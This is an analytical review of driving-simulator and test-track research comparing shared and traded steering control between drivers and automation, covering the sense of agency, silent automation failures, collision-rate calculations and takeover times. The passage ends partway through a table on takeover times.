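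Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency rises with automation and starts to decline beyond 90%, but their ratings support a weaker claim. Felt control stopped rising after 33% automation and had begun to decline by 80%. Beyond 90%, it was lower than with no automation.

The same formula describes input mixing in a steer-by-wire car when the automation steers toward the target. With the automation's share at 90%, a driver who turned the wheel 10 degrees to avoid a motorcyclist would add only 1 degree to the command sent to the road wheels. In normal driving, that driver might truthfully report feeling as much in control as in a manual car, but the rating would be a poor guide to whether the driver could correct an error.

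The joystick movements are also concerning because participants' own tracking strayed further from the target as automation increased from 80%. The cursor they saw stayed close to the target, so nothing on the screen gave them a reason to correct themselves.

Haptic shared control should be less misleading in this respect, because drivers can feel the automation's torque and the wheel shows where the car is steering. Ueda and colleagues' joystick gave no force feedback. But haptic guidance could produce a similar effect if it supplies nearly all the torque for a bend, because drivers whose hands merely follow the wheel still see the car go where it should.

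*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports on a system that blended the user's commands with its own. Giving the system more autonomy improved performance but lowered the user's sense of agency. The paper adds that users in earlier studies sometimes preferred to control a robot directly even though they did worse.

The type of assistance may explain part of the disagreement. The 2019 review describes a remotely operated construction machine that blended the operator's path with an ideal one. Operators performed better and felt about as much agency as under manual control. When the machine helped by heading for the goal, their sense of agency fell sharply. For steering, this favours guidance that follows the driver's movement through a bend over guidance that only brings the car to the right place at the end.

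People can also judge control separately from performance to some extent. Ueda and colleagues' participants gave full automation their highest ratings for performance but low ratings for control, and drivers in the 2021 braking experiment thought they drove better with assistance but did not report feeling more in control. Asking about both makes it easier to spot when good results have inflated a rating of control.

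### Agency under shared and traded steering

Very few of these experiments measured agency while people steered with or against a motorised wheel, and none compared agency under shared and traded steering. George and colleagues compared the two schemes using ratings of sufficient control rather than agency.

Recent driving studies have concentrated on Level 3 automation. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) studied transitions of control between driver and car in 33 participants. *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving* compared displays projected into the driver's view and found that one built around small tasks increased agency and engagement. Neither topic involves the driver feeling the automation's torque during a silent failure.

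Wen and colleagues suggest a measure that would suit a steering wheel better than binding. The car would introduce a small steering error, and researchers would see whether the driver corrected it, on the theory that people correct only what they feel they control. A motorised wheel could easily produce the error. Comparing shared and traded control would still be difficult, because a driver under traded control might have both hands in their lap. A slow correction could then reflect either a weak sense of agency or the time needed to reach the wheel.

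The claim that agency keeps drivers ready to intervene also rests on indirect evidence. The 2019 review cites a study in which drivers using cruise control braked later in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed. The 2021 article cites another in which drivers whose emergency braking system missed half of the hazards stayed most engaged and avoided every collision, while many drivers with more sensitive versions of the system crashed. A loss of agency could explain both results, but drivers in the first study may have braked later because their foot was resting away from the pedal, and those in the second may have crashed because they trusted the system too much.

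## Earlier comparisons when the automation or the driver errs

Researchers have rarely compared shared and traded control when the automation or the driver makes a mistake. De Winter and colleagues cite two articles that compared the two schemes, one by Metcalfe and colleagues (2010) and one on takeovers that the car requests. Several other experiments made much the same comparison under different names. Their failures ranged from automation that stopped working in a bend to automation that swerved into oncoming traffic.

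### A failure in a bend

Supporters of shared control often cite an experiment at the German Aerospace Center, reported in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008). Ten people aged 18 to 59 drove a simulated car along 3.5 km of winding two-way road, steering with a motorised sidestick, a small joystick that can push back against the hand. The four modes were manual driving, light guidance ("tight rein"), strong guidance ("loose rein") and full automation. With the loose rein, drivers only had to add a little force in bends and to accelerate, and under full automation they could let go of the stick.

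At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a bend. All five drivers under full automation left the road, while all five with the loose rein stayed on it, although some briefly drove in the opposite lane. If five of the ten drivers would have left the road whichever mode they used, the probability that all five were in the automated group would be 1 in 252. Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary and advise caution because they had not yet analysed them statistically.

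De Winter and colleagues' article describes the failure as silent, but an acoustic warning announced it. The drivers under full automation therefore ran off the road despite an alarm, which is a worse result than the article suggests. The warning also makes the experiment less informative about silent failures. A driver with the loose rein would feel the guidance disappear, but the results from these ten drivers don't show whether that feeling would have been enough without the sound.

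The two groups also differed in ways besides how they divided the steering. Drivers with the loose rein had a hand on the stick and were already adding force in the bend, whereas the others might have had to reach for it. Full automation also freed people to do other things. In runs with a visual search task, they completed an average of 35.2 searches, compared with 6.6 in manual driving. Traded control with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road could have produced a different result. The loose rein also included a feature that warned drivers who left the lane and then steered them back, and Flemisch and colleagues do not say whether it still worked after the failure.

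### Obstacles that only one of them could see

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), a University of Michigan study, tested errors by both the driver and the automation. Eleven drivers followed the centre line of a simulated road at 36 km/h and steered around ten cylinders, each 2 metres wide. Each cylinder appeared 40 metres ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid it. In every run, the researchers randomly chose two cylinders to hide from the driver and another two to hide from the automation. Drivers knew that this would happen, but did not know where.

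The drivers used three schemes that combined them with the automation:

- Haptic shared control: both applied torque throughout the run.
- Autopilot: the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over, and resumed when the driver pressed it again.
- Active Safety: the driver steered until the automation expected a collision and took over.

In the other two conditions, the driver or the automation drove alone. Each avoided every cylinder it could detect and hit the rest. At least one of them could detect each cylinder, so a perfect team would have hit none.

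| Scheme | Both could detect it | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | All cylinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

Haptic shared control had the fewest collisions, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that it supported the best overall performance. The collision counts alone do not establish this, because the choice of control scheme had no reliable overall effect on collisions. The only reliable differences were that Active Safety had more collisions than the other two schemes when the driver could not see the cylinder. When the automation missed the cylinder, the case that matters most for a Level 2 car, Autopilot had one collision and haptic shared control had two.

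The evidence for haptic shared control comes from how drivers steered around the cylinders they avoided. They began to swerve 11.25 metres before the cylinder on average with haptic shared control and 10.39 metres before it with Autopilot. The difference was statistically reliable, but at 36 km/h it is less than a tenth of a second. After automation errors, drivers using Autopilot also swung out further, typically 3.15 metres from the centre line compared with 2.87. They had to realise that the automation had missed the cylinder and then press a button before they could steer. A scheme that yields to a push on the wheel, like the one George and colleagues later built, would remove the need to press the button, but drivers would still have to notice the error.

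Drivers and automation working together also hit nine of the 594 cylinders that both could detect, whereas drivers alone had avoided all 264 visible cylinders and the automation alone had avoided all 24 it could detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the added automation to a back-seat driver who causes mistakes. Only one of the nine collisions happened under haptic shared control, so the experiment provides little evidence that haptic sharing was the cause.

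Active Safety used a steering gain nearly 40% higher than the other schemes so that it could overpower the driver, yet drivers still hit 19 of the 66 cylinders they could not see. Many would not let go when the wheel suddenly turned on a road that looked empty. With haptic shared control, the torque was weaker but drivers had felt it all along, and they hit only three. Familiarity with the automation's torque may therefore matter as much as its strength.

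Two features of the experiment probably helped shared control. The automation replanned its path every 0.3 seconds from the current angle of the wheel, so it adjusted to whatever the driver had begun to do. Automation that holds to a fixed path would resist the driver for longer. Drivers also knew that the automation would miss two cylinders in every run of about 90 seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that people would probably handle a rare fault differently.

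### Passing too close to a parked car

Automation can also choose a path that is safe but uncomfortable. Petermeijer and colleagues' 2022 test-track experiment with a parked car compared shared and traded control in this situation, using the same control algorithm for both. Under shared control, drivers could correct the path against the counter-torque and keep the automation on, whereas under traded control they took over and switched it off. Drivers preferred shared control, but De Winter and colleagues give no figures for how strongly.

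This preference makes sense for a small, temporary correction. A driver who wants to pass half a metre further out may have no objection to the rest of the automation's steering, but traded control makes them give all of it up. Under shared control, they can make the correction against little resistance. With the feedback settings in Scholtens and colleagues' simulator, a car running parallel to its reference path, half a metre away, would produce a counter-torque of only about 0.04 newton metres.

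The comparison is more informative about disuse than about collisions. The drivers disliked the automation's path and were able to correct it under both schemes. These findings may not apply to a driver who has not noticed a problem or has only one second to act.

### One second to swerve

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) report a second Michigan experiment, with different drivers, different automation and a much shorter warning, in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*. This automation steered only in emergencies. Forty-eight people aged 20 to 30 drove at 60 km/h in the right-hand lane. Pedestrians, deer or vehicles came out from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, 17 metres ahead. The automation then swerved left around them and brought the car back.

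The researchers gave each group of 16 drivers a different steering wheel:

- Decoupled: the car ignored the driver's steering during the manoeuvre, although the driver could still feel the automation's torque.
- Stiff: the driver could steer against a spring of 18.46 newton metres per radian.
- Soft: the same arrangement, with a spring of 5.96 newton metres per radian.

Holding the stiff wheel 10 degrees from the automation's target takes about 3.2 newton metres of torque, and holding the soft wheel there takes about 1.0. Even the soft wheel's spring was about four times as stiff as the maximum that Zwaan allowed for his lane-keeping controller.

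Drivers were told that the automation would always help them avoid obstacles, and it did so eight times for each driver in the main trials. In the last trial, it failed without warning. For half of each group, an obstacle appeared and the automation did nothing ("idle" automation). For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic although there was no obstacle ("adversarial" automation).

| What the automation did | Decoupled wheel | Stiff wheel | Soft wheel |
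|---|---|---|---|
| Swerved correctly | 0 of 128 hit (0%) | 6 of 128 (4.7%) | 29 of 128 (22.7%) |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Swerved into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 (100%) | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |

When the automation was right, each step towards more driver influence led to more collisions, and all the differences were reliable. When it swerved into traffic, drivers with the soft wheel crashed less often than either other group. Drivers with the stiff wheel could in principle override the automation, but they reported that they had recognised its failure and been unable to overpower it in time.

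The idle failures need a different explanation because the automation never switched on, so no group had to steer against it. Any difference between the groups must come from what drivers had learned to expect. Some drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted very late or not at all. With only eight drivers per group, however, the differences could be due to chance.

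Drivers with the soft wheel hit 23% of the obstacles when the automation swerved correctly and 25% when it did nothing. The 25% comes from only two collisions, but the similar rates suggest that soft guidance added little in the one second available. The experiment had no group that always drove manually, so it did not test this directly.

### De Winter's calculation

De Winter uses these results to argue that trading would save more lives in emergencies. His calculation combines each scheme's collision rate when the automation works with its rate when the automation fails. If r is the automation's reliability (the share of emergencies it handles correctly), c the collision rate when it is correct and f the rate when it fails, then

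collisions per 1,000 emergencies = 1,000 × [r·c + (1 − r)·f]

The calculation uses the collision rate in the adversarial failures as f. At 99% reliability (r = 0.99), the stiff wheel gives 1,000 × (0.99 × 0.047 + 0.01 × 0.875), or about 55 collisions. The same calculation gives 10 for the decoupled wheel and 228 for the soft wheel. At other values of r, the gap narrows and eventually reverses.

| Reliability | Decoupled wheel | Stiff wheel | Soft wheel |
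|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 60% | 400 | 378 | 286 |

At 75% reliability, de Winter's ranking still holds, but the decoupled wheel's advantage over the stiff one has shrunk to four collisions in 1,000. To find where two schemes tie, set their totals equal and solve for r. If scheme 1 gives the driver more influence than scheme 2, the answer is

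r* = (f₂ − f₁) / [(f₂ − f₁) + (c₁ − c₂)]

The numerator is the number of collisions that driver influence prevents per failure, and c₁ − c₂ is the number it adds per correct swerve. The soft and decoupled wheels tie at 0.625 ÷ (0.625 + 0.227), or 73.4%, and the stiff and decoupled wheels tie at 72.7%. The decoupled wheel has the fewest collisions above 73.4%, and the soft wheel has the fewest below it. The stiff wheel never has the fewest, because it allows some of the driver's mistakes while blocking nearly all of the rescues.

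That ranking depends on the kind of failure. With the rates for idle automation, the soft wheel would rank first below about 58% reliability, the stiff wheel between about 58% and 84%, and the decoupled wheel above about 84%.

### What the calculation assumes

With the decoupled wheel, the researchers disconnected the driver and programmed the automation to avoid every obstacle when it worked and to collide when it turned adversarial. The results of zero collisions in 128 and eight in eight, respectively, were therefore certain in advance. De Winter's figure of 10 per 1,000 comes directly from his assumption that the automation fails 1% of the time.

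Disconnecting the driver is also an extreme form of traded control. De Winter acknowledges in a note that the wheel was decoupled, but his argument is about trading in general. In George and colleagues' version, a light push would have made the automation yield. A driver could then have overridden an adversarial swerve without resistance, but a startled driver could also have cancelled a correct swerve by clutching the wheel. The Michigan experiment did not test such a system, so the calculation gives no basis for ranking it.

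The adversarial failures should be counted separately from emergencies, because they happened on a clear road and the automation itself created the danger. Their number depends on how long the automation is switched on, whereas real emergencies are rare. At the collision rates above, the decoupled wheel loses its advantage over the soft one at about 363 false swerves per 1,000 real emergencies. If a driver needs an emergency swerve once in ten years, one false swerve in about 28 years is enough to erase that advantage. Automation that handles 99% of real emergencies correctly could still make false swerves more often than that.

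Eight drivers per failure are too few to locate the tie between the soft and decoupled wheels precisely. Three collisions among eight drivers give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%. With those two limits in the formula, the tie could fall anywhere from 52% to 80%, even if every other rate is exact.

The formula also assumes that f is the same at every level of reliability. Drivers who experience a failure every week will probably watch more closely than drivers who have never experienced one, as the lumberjack hypothesis predicts. The Michigan drivers had seen only successes and believed that the automation would always work, so their failure rates apply better to highly reliable automation than to automation that fails a quarter of the time. More frequent failures might make drivers with the soft wheel better at rescues, so the tie could lie at a higher reliability than the formula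 gives.

This would not change the result at 99%. Even if drivers with the soft wheel avoided a collision every time the automation failed, they would still have 224 collisions per 1,000 emergencies, because they collided so often when the automation was right. De Winter therefore has a good case for emergency steering that rarely activates falsely, but it does not apply to everyday lane centring.

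### The same stiffness in both directions

The spring model of a shared wheel explains why stiffness has opposite effects when the automation errs and when the driver errs. With an illustrative arm stiffness of 6 newton metres per radian, a driver would move the soft wheel about halfway from the automation's target to their own, and the stiff wheel only a quarter of the way. These fractions don't depend on who is right, so the stiff wheel reduces how much of a correct swerve a frightened driver can undo, but also how much of a faulty one an alert driver can undo.

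Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the steering wheel stiff when the automation's confidence is high and soft when it is low. This should help when the automation can detect that its sensors are unreliable. Like the other adaptive designs, it would not help with errors made at high confidence, such as a swerve around an obstacle that isn't there.

Traded control has the same problem in its switching threshold. With a low threshold, a driver can easily cancel the automation's manoeuvre, whether it is mistaken or correct. Raising the threshold protects correct manoeuvres but delays the driver's correction of mistaken ones. Before the Michigan experiment, researchers had divided 45 drivers on a test track between a temporarily decoupled wheel, a coupled wheel and manual driving. Drivers with the decoupled wheel could regain the steering by countersteering past a threshold. They avoided obstacles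 better than drivers whose wheel stayed coupled, but were less able to counteract a false swerve.

The choice is less severe when drivers have more time. On the obstacle course, where drivers had about four seconds, those who shared the steering with the automation hit 0.5% of the cylinders that both could detect and 3% of those the automation missed. With one second and a soft wheel, the rates were 23% and 25%. The two experiments also differed in speed, in the automation and in whether drivers expected failures, so time cannot explain the whole gap. But a driver with one second mostly just reacts, while four seconds is enough to feel what the wheel is doing, look at the road and decide whether to resist.

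## A 2026 experiment linking steering conflict to perceived control

The earlier experiments on faulty automation mainly counted collisions and measured how people steered. George and colleagues also asked drivers after every run how much control they had felt and whether the car had seemed to understand them, then compared the answers with the torques on the wheel. They regard the study mainly as a trial of a method for evaluating meaningful human control and consider its findings about shared and traded control preliminary.

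### Turning a philosophical standard into ratings

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow the reasons of the relevant humans. The tracing condition requires at least one human to be answerable for what the system does.

In the motorcyclist case, the driver has an obvious reason to steer away. When the automation has not detected the motorcyclist, the car tracks that reason only if the driver notices the error and can correct it. Tracing depends on whether someone can fairly be held responsible for the outcome. George and colleagues add that a design can undermine tracing by discouraging drivers from using the control they have. Regulators, manufacturers and other road users may also be relevant, but this experiment covered only the driver.

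Researchers have applied the idea in different ways. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes many seemingly diverging versions and proposes a common set of principles. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, drew on interviews with Tesla users. For the simulator experiment, George and colleagues started from four properties that Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, had proposed for AI systems:

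- Moral operational design domain: the system responds to human reasons within a defined range of situations and transfers control properly when it leaves that range.
- Shared representations: human and system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other.
- Sufficient control: the human has the ability and authority to influence what the system does.
- Responsibility: the human knows that he or she is responsible, and others can trace the outcome back to that person.

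Drivers rated one statement about sufficient control and one about responsibility. Three more covered shared representations: whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car's behaviour, and whether the two were working towards the same goal. No rating covered the first of the four properties, and two further statements, on safety and trust, fell outside all four.

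George and colleagues acknowledge that this translation loses much of the philosophical idea. The ratings of understanding do not show whether the driver's view of the traffic matched the automation's model of it. The responsibility rating measures whether drivers felt responsible, not whether a crash could be traced back to them. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) concludes from simulator experiments that driving data can capture parts of tracking, but that behaviour alone cannot establish tracing.

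### Eight runs, eight failures

The 13 men and 11 women sat in a fixed-base simulator, so they saw the car swerve in their headsets but did not feel it move. Each run covered about 1.4 km of straight and winding road and took about 103 seconds. There were nine vehicles ahead and five oncoming, and the car repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake.

After four practice drives, each of the 24 drivers completed one manual run and then eight automated runs, four under each scheme in random order. Each of the 192 automated runs included one silent failure, in which the automation steered into the path of one of the two motorcyclists on the road. The researchers varied that motorcyclist's position among the other vehicles from run to run, so although drivers knew that something would go wrong, they didn't know where.

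Reaction time and time to collision were measured only during the failure, but the other measures covered the whole run, including ordinary overtaking. A driver's peak torque might therefore have come from trying to return to the lane earlier or later than the automation did. The average mostly reflects conflict between driver and automation when nothing was seriously wrong.

Only comparisons among the automated runs are fair. The manual run always came first, so practice could explain any difference between it and the later runs.

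### How behaviour differed between the schemes

George and colleagues analysed each measure with a regression that gave every driver a separate baseline. They expressed the results in standard deviations of that measure. A positive value below means the measure was higher under traded control.

| Measure | Traded relative to shared control | p | Variation due to the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 | under 0.001 | 44% |
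| Number of takeovers | −1.37 | under 0.001 | 47% |
| Peak steering torque | 0.57 | under 0.001 | 8% |
| Lowest time to collision | −0.35 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Average steering conflict | −0.10 | 0.42 | under 1% |
| Jerk (abruptness of the car's motion) | −0.10 | 0.36 | under 1% |
| Deviation from the programmed path | −0.10 | 0.48 | under 1% |
| Steering reversals | 0.00 | 0.99 | under 1% |

The last column is the square of half the standardised difference, which approximates the share of variation when the runs divide evenly between two schemes. This column is not in the article.

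Drivers who shared control reacted sooner, used less peak force and had more takeovers. George and colleagues conclude that sharing control keeps drivers more engaged and reduces the need for forceful corrections.

The practical size of the delay depends on how widely reaction times varied. If their standard deviation was 0.5 seconds, drivers reacted about 0.67 seconds later under traded control, and the car would travel about 9 metres in that time. With a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, it would travel less than 2 metres during the delay.

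The result for time to collision is less certain because the article reports it inconsistently. The table gives a p-value of 0.03 and marks the prediction of a larger margin under sharing as accepted, but the accompanying text reports no significant difference. If the table is right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.67 to −0.03, so the advantage of sharing could be moderate or close to zero.

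The peak torques are surprising because the spring model predicts a higher torque under shared control. Drivers may have reacted later under traded control and then swerved harder, or they may have pushed against the automation, overshot when its torque disappeared and had to steer back. Some drivers mentioned overshoots in their written answers, but the peak over a whole run cannot show which explanation is right.

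The experiment detected no difference in conflict between the schemes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.14, so traded control could still have reduced conflict by about a third of a standard deviation.

### Feeling understood and feeling in control

The data supported only one of the 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings. More steering conflict went with a lower rating of how well the car understood the driver (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). The effect is modest whether or not the ratings were standardised like the behavioural measures. One standard deviation more conflict went with a rating lower by about a third of a standard deviation if they were, or about a third of a point on a ten-point scale if they were not.

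The automation did not understand the drivers, and George and colleagues point out that low conflict can make people feel understood even when the car does not adapt to them. Designers may therefore be able to create this feeling through tuning alone, which is encouraging for comfort. The safety implications are less encouraging, because a driver may feel understood after eight smooth overtakes even when the car is about to steer into a motorcyclist.

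The data also do not show that conflict caused the lower ratings. Drivers who disliked how the automation overtook might have both resisted it more and rated it lower. To test this, an experiment would have to vary the strength of the opposing torque while keeping the path the same.

Ratings of sufficient control, however, rose with conflict under shared control (0.39, p = 0.01). The researchers had not predicted this link and found it in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. If it holds, it counts against the expectation, implied by de Winter's arguments, that drivers who share the steering feel less in control as conflict rises. Perhaps drivers who pushed against the automation noticed that they could overpower it, and so felt in command of the car even if they also felt misunderstood by it.

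Slower reactions were associated with higher ratings of control (0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They considered whether drivers who felt in control had become complacent, watching less carefully and reacting later. But they noted that this explanation did not fit the comparison between schemes, because shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions.

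That comparison does not rule out complacency. The regression adjusted for the scheme, so the slope reflects differences among runs with the same scheme. Even if everyone reacted faster under shared control, confident drivers could have reacted later than cautious ones under both schemes.

George and colleagues also suggest that drivers who react late may feel more control because they have to make a larger correction than drivers who react early. They tentatively link this to sensory attenuation and intentional binding, but measured neither.

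The regression offers a third explanation. The article describes it both as including all the behavioural measures together and as including one measure at a time. If the result came from the full version, the slope compares runs with the same time to collision, peak torque and conflict. A driver who starts later but keeps the same distance from the motorcyclist without pushing harder probably faced an easier failure or steered more skilfully, and either could justify a higher rating of control.

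Drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers made no predictions about how the schemes would affect ratings, so they call these differences exploratory. The schemes did not differ detectably in how well drivers felt the car understood them, and responsibility ratings were fairly high under both.

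One other exploratory result is reported inconsistently. The article reports that under traded control, drivers felt better understood by the car when the time to collision was larger, but it gives the slope as −0.253, which would mean the reverse. George and colleagues use the positive reading to argue that people judge the car's understanding by particular moments. Until they correct the sign or the wording, the result supports neither reading. Drivers' explanations of their ratings do support the argument, because they described particular moments.

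### What drivers wrote about resistance and timing

At the end of the session, participants wrote answers to open questions about both schemes. These answers are the study's interview evidence, although the researchers did not interview the drivers and could not ask follow-up questions.

Resistance from the wheel affected several ratings. Under both schemes, drivers complained that opposing forces took control away from them. One driver found the forces more invasive under traded control, even though that scheme was designed to yield to a light push. Strong resistance also made a driver feel that the car had not understood them. Drivers said they had more control when they could easily override the automation and always had access to the wheel.

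Drivers also complained about timing. One said the car returned to its lane too early, risking a crash. Others said it made manoeuvres too early or too late, which made its behaviour harder to understand. A softer wheel would make such errors easier to correct but would not prevent them, because the automation would still follow a path the driver did not want.

Four drivers said that having to readapt after the abrupt transfer under traded control reduced their sense of control. But one of the four also felt that the car understood them because it handed over the steering immediately when they intervened.

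Drivers were more positive about subtle guidance. Some said light torque helped them understand what the automation was about to do, and one said small steering corrections made it feel like teamwork. But drivers felt less like partners when they had to correct a path they had not wanted, and even helpful torque could become intrusive if it was too strong.

Responsibility depended more on the situation and on how drivers understood their role. One driver described supervising under traded control and driving as in manual mode under shared control, and felt responsible in both. Others felt less responsible on a monotonous straight road, when their hands were off the wheel under traded control, or when shared control seemed to force them into a maneuver.

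George and colleagues told all drivers that they were responsible for intervening. They conclude that this instruction was enough for drivers to accept the role, even if the system limited their ability to fulfil it. Suryana makes a stronger claim in a proposition accompanying the dissertation, that people keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The experiment met that condition because the simulated car steered towards a motorcyclist in every run. If a car works well for months, its owner would not keep seeing the situation as hazardous and could gradually feel less responsible, which this experiment could not detect.

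The written answers are better evidence of what can bother drivers than of how often it does, because George and colleagues often cite only one or two people for a theme. Two researchers coded the answers and initially agreed on 38 of 57 factors (67%). This was slightly below the 72% expected by chance from how often each marked a factor as present, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was negative (−0.20). The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of kappa when nearly every factor is present, and prefer a measure less sensitive to it, which gave 0.54. They settled the disagreements by discussion and merged the list into 47 factors.

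### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

George and colleagues caution that less simplified versions of the two schemes might produce different results. Their traded control had no takeover requests, although these could not have warned drivers of a silent failure. It also had no tone or light at each change of control, which could have shown drivers that the automation had resumed steering. Some of the difficulty drivers had with traded control may therefore have come from not knowing whether the automation was steering.

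The researchers also accept that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control, and that their single rating of perceived control did not cover situation awareness or workload. They argue that the ratings of control, understanding and cooperation fit the idea of a sense of agency, but they did not measure agency itself, so the effect of the two schemes on it is still unknown.

Drivers may have taken more risks and felt safer than they would on a real road. They could not brake, although slowing down is often the natural response to a motorcyclist in the way. One driver said that having no influence over speed reduced their sense of control. The sample was narrow, and a 90-minute session could not show how people adapt over days of use.

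In every failure, the driver could see what the automation had missed. George and colleagues suggest that future experiments include cases in which the automation detects something the driver cannot see, such as a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. This gap matters for their main design recommendation, that interventions should be effortless, because the experiment measured the benefit of easy intervention but could not show its downside, which arises when the automation is right.

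### Objections that the article does not raise

The two measures that differed most between shared and traded control were the two defined differently for each scheme. One of them, the number of takeovers, would probably be higher under shared control even if drivers behaved identically. If a driver pushes against the automation three times in two seconds, relaxing briefly between pushes, this counts as three takeovers under shared control. It counts as one under traded control because the automation stays off until the driver has relaxed for more than a second. The higher count is therefore poor evidence that shared control kept drivers more engaged, especially as average conflict did not differ detectably between the schemes.

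The reaction time measurement has a different problem, because it can end before the driver reacts. When the automation turns the wheel, a hand resting on it resists slightly even if the driver has noticed nothing. Assuming, for illustration, an arm stiffness of 6 newton metres per radian, hands that stay still produce 0.2 newton metres of torque once the wheel has turned about 2 degrees. If the automation is applying more than that in the opposite direction, the analysis records a conflict and ends the measurement.

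Resting hands can also end the reaction-time measurement under traded control, because the same torque switches off the automation. But the comparison is skewed if people held the wheel more often under shared control, and at least one driver described being disengaged from the wheel under traded control. The faster reactions under shared control could then partly reflect where people kept their hands. This would still be a real advantage, because a hand on the wheel slows the turn towards the motorcyclist and can start a correction sooner, but it would not show that the driver had detected the danger earlier. Recordings of muscle activity and eye movements could help to distinguish earlier detection from the effect of hand position.

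Time to collision is a better basis for comparing safety because it has the same definition under both schemes. Drivers sharing control reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, but their time to collision was only 0.35 standard deviations longer. Perhaps some of their early reactions were passive resistance. They might also have noticed the danger sooner but lost part of the advantage because they had to keep pushing against the automation. Under either explanation, reaction time is a poor measure of safety.

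A less obvious weakness is that the regression comparing control ratings between the schemes also adjusted for reaction time, takeovers and the other behavioural measures, several of which were strongly affected by the scheme itself. This is like comparing how tired people feel after walking or cycling to work while holding their travel time constant. The result describes only the difference that remains after adjustment, whereas a designer wants to know the total effect of choosing one scheme over the other. Comparing each driver's average ratings under the two schemes would estimate this effect more directly.

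The researchers tested 23 predictions, eight about the schemes and 15 about the ratings, each at the 5% level. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.002. The differences in reaction time, takeovers and peak torque would meet that threshold, as would the link between conflict and feeling understood. The difference in time to collision and the link between slow reactions and perceived control would not.

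The exploratory results are weaker still. George and colleagues say they did not correct these for multiple tests, to avoid missing possible links. Seven ratings and nine behavioural measures, analysed for both schemes together and for each separately, give 174 possible links beyond the 15 predicted ones. If none were real, about nine would pass the 5% test by chance. The article's text describes 13, including the positive link between conflict and perceived control under sharing.

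Practice could also have influenced the links between behaviour and ratings. Drivers met the same kind of failure eight times in the main runs, and the regression as described did not include the order of the runs. As drivers learned how late they could make a correction, they might have begun to react more slowly while feeling more in control. That would produce the unexpected link between slower reactions and feeling in control even if slow drivers do not generally feel more in control. Random ordering prevents practice from consistently favouring one scheme, but it does not remove this problem.

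The article does not report how many of the 192 failures ended in a collision, so its results cannot show whether either scheme prevented more crashes. A few crashes could go unnoticed in an average time to collision if many other drivers avoided a collision with time to spare. George and colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, so others should be able to check for collisions and compare the ratings without the adjustments.

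## Experiments on announced takeovers with and without steering guidance

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem that, in a silent failure, the driver would have to notice unaided. But the driver may be looking at a phone when the request sounds, and in most experiments the car then hands over the steering all at once. Several research groups have tried returning it gradually, with the automation guiding the wheel while the driver regains control.

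### From the request to stable steering

Van Dintel's (2019) master's thesis at Delft, *Highly Automated Driving*, divides a takeover into four actions. The driver looks at the road, works out what is happening and chooses a response, puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and then steers or brakes. Reaching for the wheel can overlap with looking and thinking. All four actions must fit within the time budget, which runs from the takeover request until the automation reaches its limit, such as a stationary car in the lane.

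Drivers need time to steer normally again after they start steering. Van Dintel cites one study in which they needed 6 to 9 seconds to hold a steady position in the lane, and another in which full recovery took up to 40 seconds. An instant switch gives the driver full authority at the first firm push on the wheel, long before their steering has recovered.

Switching to manual driving in a bend also disturbs the wheel itself. *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* (Sonoda, Wada and Okada, 2021) explains that the automation's torque balances the pull of the tyres, so the wheel loses its balance if that torque suddenly disappears. In Scholtens and colleagues' simulator, holding the wheel at 20 degrees takes about 1.5 newton metres. A driver who had just taken hold and was supplying 0.5 newton metres would have to triple that at once to stop the wheel from straightening.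 *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode* (Saito, Wada and Sonoda, 2018) notes that steering can become unstable during a takeover even when drivers are watching the road ahead.

### How long drivers take

Most research on takeovers measures how long they take. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver first steered, braked or pressed a button. The 520 averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most came from Level 3 automation or higher, but 62 came from Level 2.

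Comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment showed what lengthens or shortens a takeover.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
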